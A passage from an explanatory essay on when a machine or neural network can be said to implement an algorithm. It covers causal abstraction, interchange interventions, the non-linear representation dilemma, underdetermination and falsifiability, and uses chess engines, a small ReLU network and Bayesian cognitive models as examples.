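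The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, even on accounts like this one, every object performs some computation. This does little to weaken tests of whether a system runs a particular algorithm. A rock may perform some trivial computation, but nobody has a mapping from its physical states to a computation on which it searches chess positions and would have searched different ones if the pieces had been placed differently.

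### One gate with two labels

More than one map can satisfy even Chalmers's conditions. One example is a logic gate whose output voltage is high only if both inputs are high. The last two columns translate each row into bits, first with high voltage as 1 and then with low voltage as 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | High = 1 | Low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
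| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high voltage counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so this is an AND gate. If low voltage counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same hardware is an OR gate. Both maps fit the gate's parts and give the correct output for every possible input. More precise voltage measurements would not help to choose between them.

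A keyboard and a screen limit how an engineer can interpret the machine's voltages, since they fix what their own voltages represent. But she could still change what the voltages on a wire inside the processor represent, as long as she also changed her description of the gates at both ends.

Chess scores have the same ambiguity. AND returns the smaller of two bits and OR the larger, so swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one into the other. Reversing the sign of every score likewise turns a minimum into a maximum. In the small tree from the first section, Black chose between replies worth +0.2 and +0.5 to White and took the minimum. From Black's point of view the scores are −0.2 and −0.5, and Black picks the same reply by taking the maximum. Many engines are written this way, with one routine that always maximises for the side to move. The claim that an engine minimises on Black's turns therefore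 depends partly on how the scores are labelled. Reversing the signs doesn't change the length of a line, so it doesn't affect the claim that the engine searches one ply further after a check.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study neural networks have written the requirement about parts and alternatives as an equation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe both the algorithm and the machine as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value based on other variables. An *intervention* replaces some of these rules, for example by holding one variable at 1 regardless of the others.

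Let L be the low-level model, which describes the machine, and H the high-level model, which describes the algorithm. L_i is the machine after intervention i, and Run gives the values that all the variables take when a model runs. Two translations connect the models. The function τ (tau) turns machine states into algorithm states, and ω (omega) turns interventions on the machine into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the machine if, for every intervention that ω covers,

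```
τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))
```

A researcher intervenes on the machine, lets it run and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. She then translates the intervention itself and runs the algorithm with it. The machine counts as carrying out the algorithm only if the two results agree.

In a chess engine, the intervention i could change the memory cell that records whether the king is in check from "no" to "yes". Its translation ω(i) would set the algorithm's variable "in check" to "yes". If the algorithm extends checks by one ply, the remaining depth on the right side is then one higher than before. The engine passes if applying τ to its memory gives the same depth.

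In the simplest kind of causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues call *constructive*, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of machine variables. The groups don't overlap, and some machine variables may belong to none. Constructive abstraction is close to Chalmers's requirement of separate parts, but it also specifies which interventions the map must get right.

### A network worked by hand

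Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. A pair of circles and a pair of squares get yes because the objects in each pair match. A circle with a square and a star with a cross also get yes, because the objects in each pair differ. Psychologists use versions of the task to test abstract thinking in children and chimpanzees.

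The proposed algorithm is a circuit with four input bits, A1 to A4. Its variable B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4. The answer C is 1 if B1 equals B2. The circuit has three XNOR gates, each of which tests two bits for equality.

The machine is a small neural network. It uses the operation described in the first section, which passes on a sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, known as ReLU. Written out, its weights amount to this:

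```
first layer     h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)      h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
                h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)      h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

second layer    k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
                k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
                k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)
                k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

output          y  = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)
```

The inputs x1 to x4 correspond to A1 to A4. The map sets B1 to 1 if h1 equals h2, B2 to 1 if h3 equals h4, and C to 1 if y is 0. The second layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

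When the inputs are bits, h1 + h2 is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The same holds for h3 + h4 and the second pair, so there are four cases to check.

| First pair | Second pair | h1 + h2 | h3 + h4 | Sum before the last ReLU | y | C from network | C from circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
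| different | same | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At least one online copy of the paper omits the minus signs in front of 0.99. Without them, the last row would give y = 1.98, which leads to the wrong answer. The weights also can't be exactly −1, because the two middle rows would then give 0.

So far the table covers only the network's answers on ordinary runs. An *interchange intervention* tests its internal values. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records an internal value. She then runs it on another input, the base, replacing the same internal value with the recorded one. People who work on neural networks usually call this activation patching.

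Take 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so C is 0. Take 1, 0, 0, 0 as the source, where the first pair differs. Replacing B1 in the circuit changes it from 1 to 0. It now equals B2, so the circuit predicts that C will change to 1. In the network, the replacement affects h1 and h2:

```
                  h1  h2  h3  h4     k1  k2  k3  k4     y       C
base              0   0   0   1      0   1   0   1      0.01    0
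source            1   0   0   0
base, patched     1   0   0   1      0   0   1   1      0       1
```

The network's answer changes as predicted, although the base input still has a matching first pair.

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's after the corresponding replacement. There are 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, so B1 has 256 tests. The network passes them all, so its accuracy is 100%. With +0.99 in the last layer, it would fail the quarter of the tests in which the source's first pair and the base's second pair both differ, and its accuracy would be 75%.

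Taking the new value from a real run avoids states that the network never reaches. Suppose someone set h1 and h2 both to 1 by hand while the second pair matched. The map would assign B1 = 1 because the two values are equal, and the circuit would output 1. But y would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network would output 0. In an ordinary run, h1 and h2 can't both be positive, because one is computed from x1 − x2 and the other from x2 − x1. The definition allows a map to leave out such states, so the mismatch doesn't count against the circuit.

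### Variables spread over several units

Trained networks rarely store each quantity in its own unit. Suppose one unit holds u + v and another holds u − v. Replacing the value of either unit changes both u and v, so no interchange intervention on a single unit can isolate u. But half the sum of the two units is u, and half their difference is v. An experimenter can therefore convert the state to these coordinates, change u alone, and convert back.

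Geiger and colleagues call such a change of coordinates a *translation*, and it must be invertible so that no information is lost. An earlier study of a network trained on hierarchical equality found no groups of units that directly matched B1 and B2, but rotating the coordinates was enough to reveal them. Researchers usually find the rotation by training it until interchange interventions in the new coordinates have the effects that the algorithm predicts. This method is called distributed alignment search.

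They therefore define a machine as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the machine. What counts as an implementation then depends heavily on which translations one permits, as another of their examples shows.

The example is a second circuit for the same task. Its variable D1 is 1 if A1 equals A2. D2 is the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step, and C simply copies D2. Nothing depends on D1, so the circuit would give the same answers without it. The translation sets B1 equal to D1 and makes B2 equal 1 exactly when D1 equals D2. Since D2 is 1 exactly when both pairs match or neither does, B2 is 1 exactly when A3 equals A4. The translated variables therefore match those of the circuit that compares the pairs separately, even though this circuit computes its answer in one step.

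The drawback appears when an experimenter intervenes. To set B1 to 1 in the second circuit, she has to fix D1 at 1 and also give D2 a new rule that ignores the first two inputs. She has then rebuilt part of the machine, so it's doubtful that her success is any evidence of how the original worked.

### Any algorithm in any network

With no limit on translations, the triviality problem returns in a stronger form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, as far as interchange interventions can test. Their theorem has five assumptions:

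- The possible inputs can be put in a list, finite or infinite, as sentences and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs apart, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, each possible output results from some setting of the activations.
- The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's variables to fit in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
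- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The last assumption limits what "any algorithm" means, so the theorem does not imply that a chess network sorts lists. But if searching ahead and recognising patterns led to the same moves in every position, a network that played those moves would match both descriptions equally well.

The other assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random. They concede that the third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

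The proof constructs a translation for each layer. The inputs produce at most countably many activation states, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the translation can give every state its own code number in each new coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole state, and with it the value of every variable in the algorithm up to that layer.

Suppose a researcher replaces one coordinate with its value from another input. The coordinates then contain a mixture of two codes. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the translation can still map it back to any activations. In the proof, it maps the mixture to activations from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are infinitely many of them, so each mixture can have its own.

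In effect, the translation is a lookup table that somebody filled in by running the algorithm. The network passes every test because the table already contains the answers. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

A theorem about infinite tables might not matter in practice, so they also tried to train such translations. One kind left the units unchanged, another was linear, and the third was an invertible neural network. On hierarchical equality, with a network that was over 99% accurate, linear translations worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third layer. From the linear results alone, an analyst might have concluded that the network computes the two equalities early and then discards them. With the neural-network translation, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, including the third.

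With the most complex translation, even an untrained network with random starting weights reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on a task with two possible answers.

Sutter and colleagues found a more extreme result in language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learned the task, but models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy when their weights were random.

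One attempt failed. An algorithm that copies the first input and then computes the answer stayed near 50% with all three kinds of translation. By the theorem, a perfect translation exists there too, but training did not find it, and further experiments suggested that the trained one was too small to express it.

### How a model that can't do the task passes the test

The theorem doesn't cover the random networks, since its last assumption is that the network solves the task, but their success has much the same explanation. A random transformer produces different activations for different sentences, so its activations contain the names and their order, although it doesn't use them. Suitable activations can also make it output either name. This is enough for a powerful translation, which can learn during training to extract the order of the names, work out the correct answer and choose activations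 that lead to it.

Translating a network's activations into new coordinates and back changes nothing if no coordinate is replaced, so a network that got the sentence wrong still gets it wrong. Interchange-intervention accuracy is measured on runs with a replacement, where the translation can affect the answer. A researcher should therefore compare it with the network's accuracy on ordinary runs. If interchange-intervention accuracy is 100% and the network can't do the task at all, the score is due to the translation.

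A network that is good at the task, as a strong chess network would be, could still be using a different algorithm from the one in the test. This comparison would not detect that, because the translation could compensate for the mismatch.

### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to forbid complicated translations, and most researchers allow only linear ones. A linear translation can rotate the coordinates but can't contain a lookup table. This restriction would also rule out the one-step circuit above, because testing whether D1 equals D2 is not a linear operation.

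Some evidence supports this choice. As the largest Pythia model learned to identify indirect objects, the accuracy of linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's performance. The most complex translation was nearly 100% accurate throughout, even before about step 3,000, when the model had barely begun to learn the task. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern makes linear translations look more trustworthy, but they could not find an argument to support that intuition. They also found that linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear translations may learn part of the task themselves.

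A linear map can also miss a real variable. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored position in the size of a signal and the symbol in its direction. Geiger and colleagues, who describe this result, knew of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear causal variable, but researchers who use only linear tools are unlikely to find one. Requiring a linear map also leaves some ambiguity. Swapping the labels of a bit replaces x with 1 − x, a very simple map, so AND and OR remain interchangeable.

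Anderson and Piccinini suggested a different restriction in 2024, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the robust mapping account. An observer who knows the exact physical state must not be able to infer more about the course of the computation than one who knows only the computational state. The rock fails because its temperature reveals whether the current 0 is the first or the second. The translation in the theorem's proof should fail too, because every coordinate identifies the whole input but is supposed to represent a single variable. But the condition may be too strict for neural networks. In the worked example, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 means that the first input was larger than the second, whereas B1 = 0 means only that they differ. Whether the network passes depends on whether "the course of the computation" includes its past.

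### Asking what the states represent

Other philosophers would accept a map only if the physical states represent what the algorithm's variables stand for and there is independent evidence that they do. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for representation from earlier work by Harding. The state must carry information about something, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

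These conditions give sensible results as long as they are applied to the machine itself. In the one-step circuit, D1 carries information about the first pair, but nothing uses that information, so D1 fails the second condition. The random language model also fails it, because the model contains the order of the names but doesn't use it.

Researchers usually show that a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and observing the output. To make the change, they need a map that locates the information in the network. If they allow any map, the random model will appear to use the information after all. Requiring that the network use the information was meant to select the right map, but testing for use already assumes one.

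It is also unclear whether computation needs representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematical theory of computation does not seem to presuppose representation, and that those who think computation needs it disagree about which representations count. A mechanistic account is based instead on the function of each part. This explains how a machine can miscompute, as when a fault makes an engine extend the wrong moves. The programmer's intentions are evidence of function in a hand-written engine, but not in a trained network.

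### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the consequence and hold that a machine implements every algorithm for which some translation exists, however strange. Even a strange translation gives an experimenter a kind of control, because it specifies how to produce each effect the algorithm predicts. But it may lack explanatory value, which they judge mainly by whether the algorithm predicts behaviour in cases nobody has examined.

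Their example is a child who has solved the equality task with shapes and faces. If she really compares the pairs separately and then compares the results, she should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, the original description was too strong. They also cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a language model would perform on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

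The most direct evidence again comes from language models. Sutter and colleagues trained a complex translation on sentences with one set of names, and its interchange-intervention accuracy was low when they tested it on sentences with other names. The same kind of translation did well on unseen sentences with familiar names. A translation that depends on the particular names does not capture a general variable for their order. Testing on held-out data is therefore not enough to detect this problem if the new cases are too similar to the training cases.

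The small ReLU network is a good test of this standard because its whole procedure is known. If it tests pairs for equality, it should work for decimals as well as bits. For the inputs 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.51, the two numbers in each pair differ, and the network correctly gives y = 0. For 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.501, they still differ, but the network incorrectly gives y of about 0.008. The error occurs whenever one pair's difference is greater than zero but less than 1/199 of the other's. The circuit therefore describes the network exactly for bits but only approximately for decimals, even though all 256 interchange interventions agreed with it.

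A failure on new inputs can also have a cause that doesn't count against the proposed algorithm. The child might not have noticed which way the arrows pointed, and so never used her method of comparison. Similarly, if a map fitted to a chess network was trained on positions where a queen gives mate and fails where a knight does, the network may use another procedure for knights, or the map may have picked out something peculiar to queens. To find out which, a researcher would have to fit a second map to the knight positions and check whether it works in the same coordinates as the first.

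## Whether a model stated at one level can be refuted

A child who fails the equality task with arrows may be using a different method from the proposed one, or she may not have noticed which way the arrows pointed. The same doubt arises whenever an algorithmic claim fails a test. A claim about a chess engine's search doesn't mention seconds or voltages. It yields a measurable prediction only together with an implementation map, which determines what to measure, and bridging assumptions, such as how long the machine spends on each position. The logic of a failed test is therefore:

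```
claim + implementation map + bridging assumptions  →  prediction
the prediction is false
so at least one of the three is false
```

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century, with an example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Foucault's experiment favoured the wave theory. Duhem argued that it refuted Newton's assumptions only as a group. A physicist could have kept the idea that light consists of particles and changed the assumption about how water acts on them.

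W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. In an extreme case, they could revise logic or decide that they had hallucinated the result.

### Finding the cause of a slow search

Suppose a programmer claims that a simple chess engine searches every line to the displayed depth, using alpha-beta and almost perfect move ordering. With 35 moves per position, Knuth and Moore's formula gives 3,001,249 final positions at depth 8. A tester believes that the engine scores a million of them per second, so he expects the search to depth 8 to take 3 seconds, but it takes 54 seconds.

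The claim may be false, for example because the engine also extends checks or tries moves in a poor order. The machine may be at fault, perhaps because it ran out of memory and moved part of the transposition table to disk. Or the map may be wrong, for example because the engine numbers its rounds from 0, so the round it displays as 8 is a nine-ply search.

| Suspect | Check that doesn't use the 54 seconds | Result if the suspect is at fault |
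|---|---|---|
| Machine | Count the final positions scored in round 8 | About 3 million, so the machine was slow |
| Map | Count the final positions in displayed round 1 from the starting position | At least 39, as in a two-ply search, instead of 20 |
| Claim | Switch off the check extension and search again | The count falls towards 3 million |

The second check works because neither side can give check in the first two plies of a game, so an extension can't account for the extra positions. If it shows that the numbering starts at 0, the corrected prediction for displayed round 8 is 54,022,499 positions, or 54 seconds, and the claim is not refuted. The correction also implies that the next round should take only about twice as long, 105 seconds, because the large steps in alpha-beta's running time now fall on even displayed depths. Saying only that the machine must have been slow would give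 the tester no such prediction.

Astronomers faced a similar choice in the nineteenth century, when Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted. They kept the mechanics and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained the discrepancy. Nobody could have known from the two failed predictions alone that the background assumption was wrong in the first case and the mechanics in the second.

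The philosopher Larry Laudan thought that people had drawn far too much from arguments like Quine's. He argued that even if a hypothesis can always be saved, saving it isn't always reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply incomplete, because Quine thought that the principles of good reasoning were themselves open to revision. But a tester and a programmer who disagree about an engine rarely disagree about arithmetic or stopwatches, so they can usually settle where the fault lies without first answering Quine's argument.

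### When a rescue is ad hoc

Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), called a theory falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. How much a claim about search depth rules out depends on its form. The claim that a chess program searches "20 plies deep" may mean that it examines every line to that depth, in which case a single missed mate within 20 plies counts against it. It may instead mean that the longest line examined reaches 20 plies. One such line proves this, but refuting it would take a complete record of the search.

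Popper accepted that a determined defender can protect any theory from refutation, so he added a rule for failed predictions. A scientist may introduce a new assumption only if the theory then rules out at least as much as before. By this rule, renumbering the engine's rounds is acceptable because it commits the tester to a definite time for every other round.

After Stockfish missed the mate in three until round 42, a bad revision would be to say that the engine searches every line except a few unusual ones. If the only way to recognise an unusual line is that Stockfish missed it, no result can refute the revised claim. A better revision would be that the engine searches every line except those that the null move cuts off. This gives up the full-width claim but leads to a new prediction, that the mate should appear much earlier with the null move switched off. Brunetti's run with a full-width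 version of Fruit doesn't test this prediction, because he used another engine and removed every kind of selectivity at once.

A rescue can also be perfectly respectable and false. Astronomers knew where to look for Vulcan, so the proposal was open to refutation.

An ambiguous claim is easy to defend improperly after it fails a test. Suppose someone says that an engine "searches 20 plies deep". He might first mean that it searches every line to that depth, then that the lines it searches average 20 plies, and then that its depth counter reaches 20. If he changes the meaning each time a test fails, no result will count against him. Each reading is falsifiable by itself, so the tester should get him to choose one before the test.

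### Different procedures with the same behaviour

Even a claim that passes every test may share its predictions with a rival, so the tests can rule out some claims without selecting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. She can't have bought six oranges, but she may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

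Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, raised this problem for theories of the mind. Psychologists were arguing over whether people remember a scene as something like a picture or as a set of sentence-like descriptions. Anderson argued that behaviour could not settle it, because a theory of memory combines a representation with processes that operate on it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Let R be the first theory's representation, P its process, and f a rule that translates R into the second theory's representation:

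```
first theory     R      →  P                    →  result
second theory    f(R)   →  undo f, P, apply f   →  f(result)
```

The theories predict the same answers once their results are converted into output. For example, a version of Marr's cash register could store prices in binary, convert them to decimal, add them by the decimal rule and convert the sum back to binary. It would print the same receipts as a decimal register, so no number of purchases would distinguish the two.

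The construction requires f to be reversible, so the two representations must preserve the same distinctions. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, counted this assumption among five fallacies in Anderson's argument. For example, a picture of a cat on a mat shows which end of the mat the cat is on. The sentence "the cat is on the mat" omits this detail, so nobody could recover the picture from it. Hayes-Roth also denied that two theories deserve equal credibility merely because one can be made to account for the other's data. Like Laudan in his reply to Quine, he accepted that a theory can be adjusted to fit the data but denied that the fit is enough to support it.

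Zenon Pylyshyn described what a better test would have to establish. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984) he called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. An algorithmic claim is a claim of strong equivalence between the machine and a description. One sign of it is that the same problems are hard for both. Two small sums show how this could separate the registers:

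| Sum | Carries in decimal | Carries in binary |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 + 2 | 1 | 0 |

If every carry takes extra time, a decimal register will be slower on 8 + 2 and a binary one on 7 + 1. But that is a bridging assumption. A register that waits a fixed time before printing any total would show no difference, and an imitation could include delays chosen to match the original. Pylyshyn therefore wanted independent evidence about which operations are basic for a system, meaning that it performs them without any further steps of the algorithm. Without such evidence, a theorist can adjust the cost of each operation until the times come out right. (Psychologists have used reaction times in this way for more than a century.)

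Measurements of the implementation can also help decide between models that fit behavior equally well. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, gives an example from research on how people learn categories. In *exemplar* models, a person remembers individual members of a category and compares new items with them. *Prototype* models replace the individual members with a summary, such as an average. For decades psychologists disagreed about which model better explained performance in a task that Medin and Schaffer introduced in 1978. Both models fitted people's choices very well.

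Mack, Preston and Love scanned people's brains during this task in 2013 and used machine learning to measure how well brain activity predicted the changes in each model's internal state from one item to the next. Brain activity predicted the exemplar model's changes better. The comparison assumes that the correct model's states should be easier to recover from a brain scan, which seems reasonable but could fail if the scanner detects one kind of state more easily than another. The result also doesn't show that the exemplar model is true. Duhem's second objection to crucial experiments applies here, since refuting one of two theories proves the other only if there can't be a third.

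### Whether the parts have to match

Some philosophers would say that we shouldn't look to brain scans to refute a higher-level model. Jerry Fodor's 1974 essay *Special Sciences* is the classic defence. An economic law about money holds for coins, banknotes and cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. A physicist could describe each transaction, but a list of those descriptions wouldn't be a law of physics. Fodor concluded that the generalisations of a higher-level science are *autonomous*, in the sense that they can be true and useful even if they match nothing simple at the level below.

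McClamrock adds that a higher-level explanation can be independent of implementation no matter how many realisations actually exist. It is independent if the processes it describes would account for the behaviour whatever mechanism carried them out. Classical genetics can predict the distribution of inherited traits without any information about DNA, and it still could if DNA were the only possible carrier of genes.

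David Kaplan and Carl Craver set a stricter standard in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argued that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism that produces it, and the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. A model can meet this standard even if it leaves out detail. A model that fails it may still predict the data accurately, but Kaplan and Craver would say that it only describes the phenomenon.

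Neither side was writing about chess engines, but their positions have different consequences for the claim that an engine searches one ply further after a check:

| Measurement | Autonomy view | Mapping view |
|---|---|---|
| A line gets no further when its moves give check than when they don't, with everything else equal | Counts against the claim | Counts against the claim |
| The engine runs on a different chip, with different voltages | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
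| No state of the machine corresponds to "remaining depth", even spread over many parts | Not a refutation by itself | The claim doesn't explain the search |
| Such a state exists, but changing it has no effect on the search | A reason to check the map, and a refutation only if other evidence agrees | The proposed mechanism is wrong |

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. Fodor's argument protects generalisations that hold across many systems. If Stockfish turned out not to use singular extensions, the method would still work in the engines that do. The argument gives much less protection to the claim that a particular machine uses a certain procedure, because that claim is about steps the machine goes through. Something in the machine has to correspond to those steps, although it needn't be a single memory cell or a neat group of neurons. If investigators can't find it,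 the fault may lie in their assumptions about how the steps map onto the machine, so even Kaplan and Craver's requirement is subject to Duhem's problem.

### Models that leave the procedure open

A model at the computational level makes no claim about the steps a system takes, so there are fewer ways to refute it. Many recent examples in psychology use Bayes's rule, which combines a *prior* (the probability of each possibility before the evidence arrives) with a *likelihood* (the probability of the evidence under each possibility). To predict decisions, a model also needs a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each outcome. The modeller then compares the best possible answer with what people do.

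Jones and Love, in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), objected that Bayesian models of cognition have too few constraints, because they leave out most data about mental processes and modellers seldom measure the environment that their assumptions are supposed to describe. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), went further and argued that a modeller can make almost any behaviour look nearly optimal by choosing priors, likelihoods and utilities after seeing the behaviour.

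One of their examples is the perception of speed. Objects tend to look slower when contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002 Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained the illusion with a prior that favours slow movement. The prior has more influence when visual evidence is less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence indicates 30 km/h and the prior is centred on 0. If the evidence gets 90% of the weight in clear air and 50% in fog, the perceived speeds are 27 and 15 km/h.

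Weiss and colleagues said they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers later found that fast objects often look faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli replied that the Bayesian model could fit such results with a prior that rises at high speeds. In the invented example, moving the centre of the prior to 40 km/h changes the perceived speeds to 31 in clear air and 35 in fog, which reverses the illusion. As Bowers and Davis complain, the only reason Stocker and Simoncelli gave for their new prior was that it would fit the data.

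Researchers have the same freedom when they choose a utility function. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, but they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie suggested in 2009 that jumping early is optimal because a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal while standing still than while jumping. Bowers and Davis find this plausible but point out that if goalkeepers did wait, researchers could call that optimal too, by using a utility function that counted only goals.

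Someone could defend a chess engine in the same way. When Stockfish misses a mate in three, they could say that its goal is to win, not to win quickly. But Stockfish's code scores a shorter mate higher than a longer one, which is independent evidence about its goal, whereas nobody can look up a goalkeeper's utility function.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs*, replied that the critics had confused models with frameworks. They argued that a particular Bayesian model, with its prior and other assumptions written down, is as falsifiable as any other hypothesis, and cited Duhem on the limits of falsifiability. The Bayesian approach as a whole is a framework, a set of tools for building models. No experiment can directly refute a framework, including evolution by natural selection and the germ theory of disease. Frameworks are judged instead by whether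 their models make new predictions that experiments confirm or have to be patched repeatedly.

They also denied that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. Modellers who use neural networks to study reading often make a word's resting activation proportional to the logarithm of its frequency because this fits the data. A Bayesian at least has to state the corresponding assumption openly. Some modellers also measure their priors. Griffiths and Tenenbaum, for example, estimated the prior from real data about everyday quantities when they studied how people predict them.

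Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, answered that they had never accused Bayesian models of having more free parameters than other models. They agreed that a framework should be judged by how productive it is, but thought the Bayesian one was doing poorly because its supporters rarely compared their models with serious non-Bayesian alternatives. In Norris's model of reading, for example, the letter coding had changed between versions and the prior could absorb new factors as the data required, while the claim that readers are nearly optimal stayed the same.

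By this stage the two sides agreed on most of the logic. The critics have the better case on the speed illusion, because a prior introduced to fit one surprising result is ad hoc until someone tests it against other evidence. A researcher could measure how fast objects usually move, or estimate the prior from one task and use it to predict performance in another. Griffiths and colleagues are right that Bayesians can do this, and that other modellers need to do it too.

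Researchers agreed less about what Bayesian models imply at the algorithmic level. Griffiths and colleagues compare most of them to aerodynamics, which explains what a wing has to achieve without describing muscles and bones. *The imaginary fundamentalists* (Chater, Goodman and colleagues, 2011), an earlier reply to Jones and Love, said that Bayesian researchers were deeply concerned with algorithms. Both can be true, but a reader has to know whether a paper makes a claim about algorithms before deciding what would refute it. Shi and colleagues showed in 2010 that remembering examples and comparing new items with them can approximate Bayesian inference, because the stored examples act as samples from the prior. The brain scans that favoured the exemplar model are therefore not evidence against a Bayesian account of what category learning achieves, though they would count against the stronger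 claim that people explicitly store and multiply probabilities.

### Testing from the middle

Love proposes starting with a model at the algorithmic level, which specifies representations and steps and predicts behaviour. Researchers can then test the model by comparing it with the best solution to the problem, at the level above, and with measurements of the brain, at the level below.

In his main downward example, people learned a rule for sorting items into two categories, along with some exceptions. Davis, Love and Preston fitted a model called SUSTAIN, which groups similar items into clusters, to the participants' choices. For each trial they calculated how strongly the model recognised the item and how much it corrected itself after feedback. Activity in the medial temporal lobes, a region important for memory, followed both quantities. A simpler analysis that only compared exceptions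 with ordinary items found no significant difference in brain activity, so the researchers would have missed this pattern without the model. However, this kind of analysis assumes that the model is correct, and another model might have tracked the same activity, so the comparison of exemplar and prototype models is a stronger test.

In the upward direction, Love suggests looking for places where the algorithm departs from the ideal solution and explaining why. Some Bayesians attribute such departures to limited capacity and hold that people come as close to the ideal as their memory and time allow. Love objects that people fall short for other reasons too, and that in some tasks greater capacity makes them do worse.

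Stockfish's missed mate in three shows how to distinguish these explanations. Stockfish visited thousands of times as many nodes as full-width Fruit before it found the mate, so a lack of computing time doesn't explain the miss. If the null move is responsible, the long delays should be concentrated in positions where the defender would be safe if he could pass. A tester could also look at a lower level, in the engine's memory, for the moment when the engine abandons the mating line after letting the defender pass. If that never happens, the null move is not the explanation.

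## What source code proves about the running program

A tester who blames the null move for Stockfish's delay in finding a mate in three can start by reading the source code to see when the engine tries a null move. For a hand-written program, the code is often the easiest evidence to get, and sometimes it is enough to confirm or refute a claim. But other claims depend on what happened when a particular machine ran the program.

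### What a reader can settle from the code

Suppose the claim is that an engine uses singular extensions. A restricted rule, roughly of the kind that Stockfish adopted in 2009, could look like this inside the search routine (the numbers are invented):

```
nodes = nodes + 1
if depth >= 8 and the transposition table holds a move that reached a bound:
    target = score of that move − 0.5
    rival  = best score among the other moves, searched to depth / 2
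    if rival < target:
        search that move one ply deeper
```

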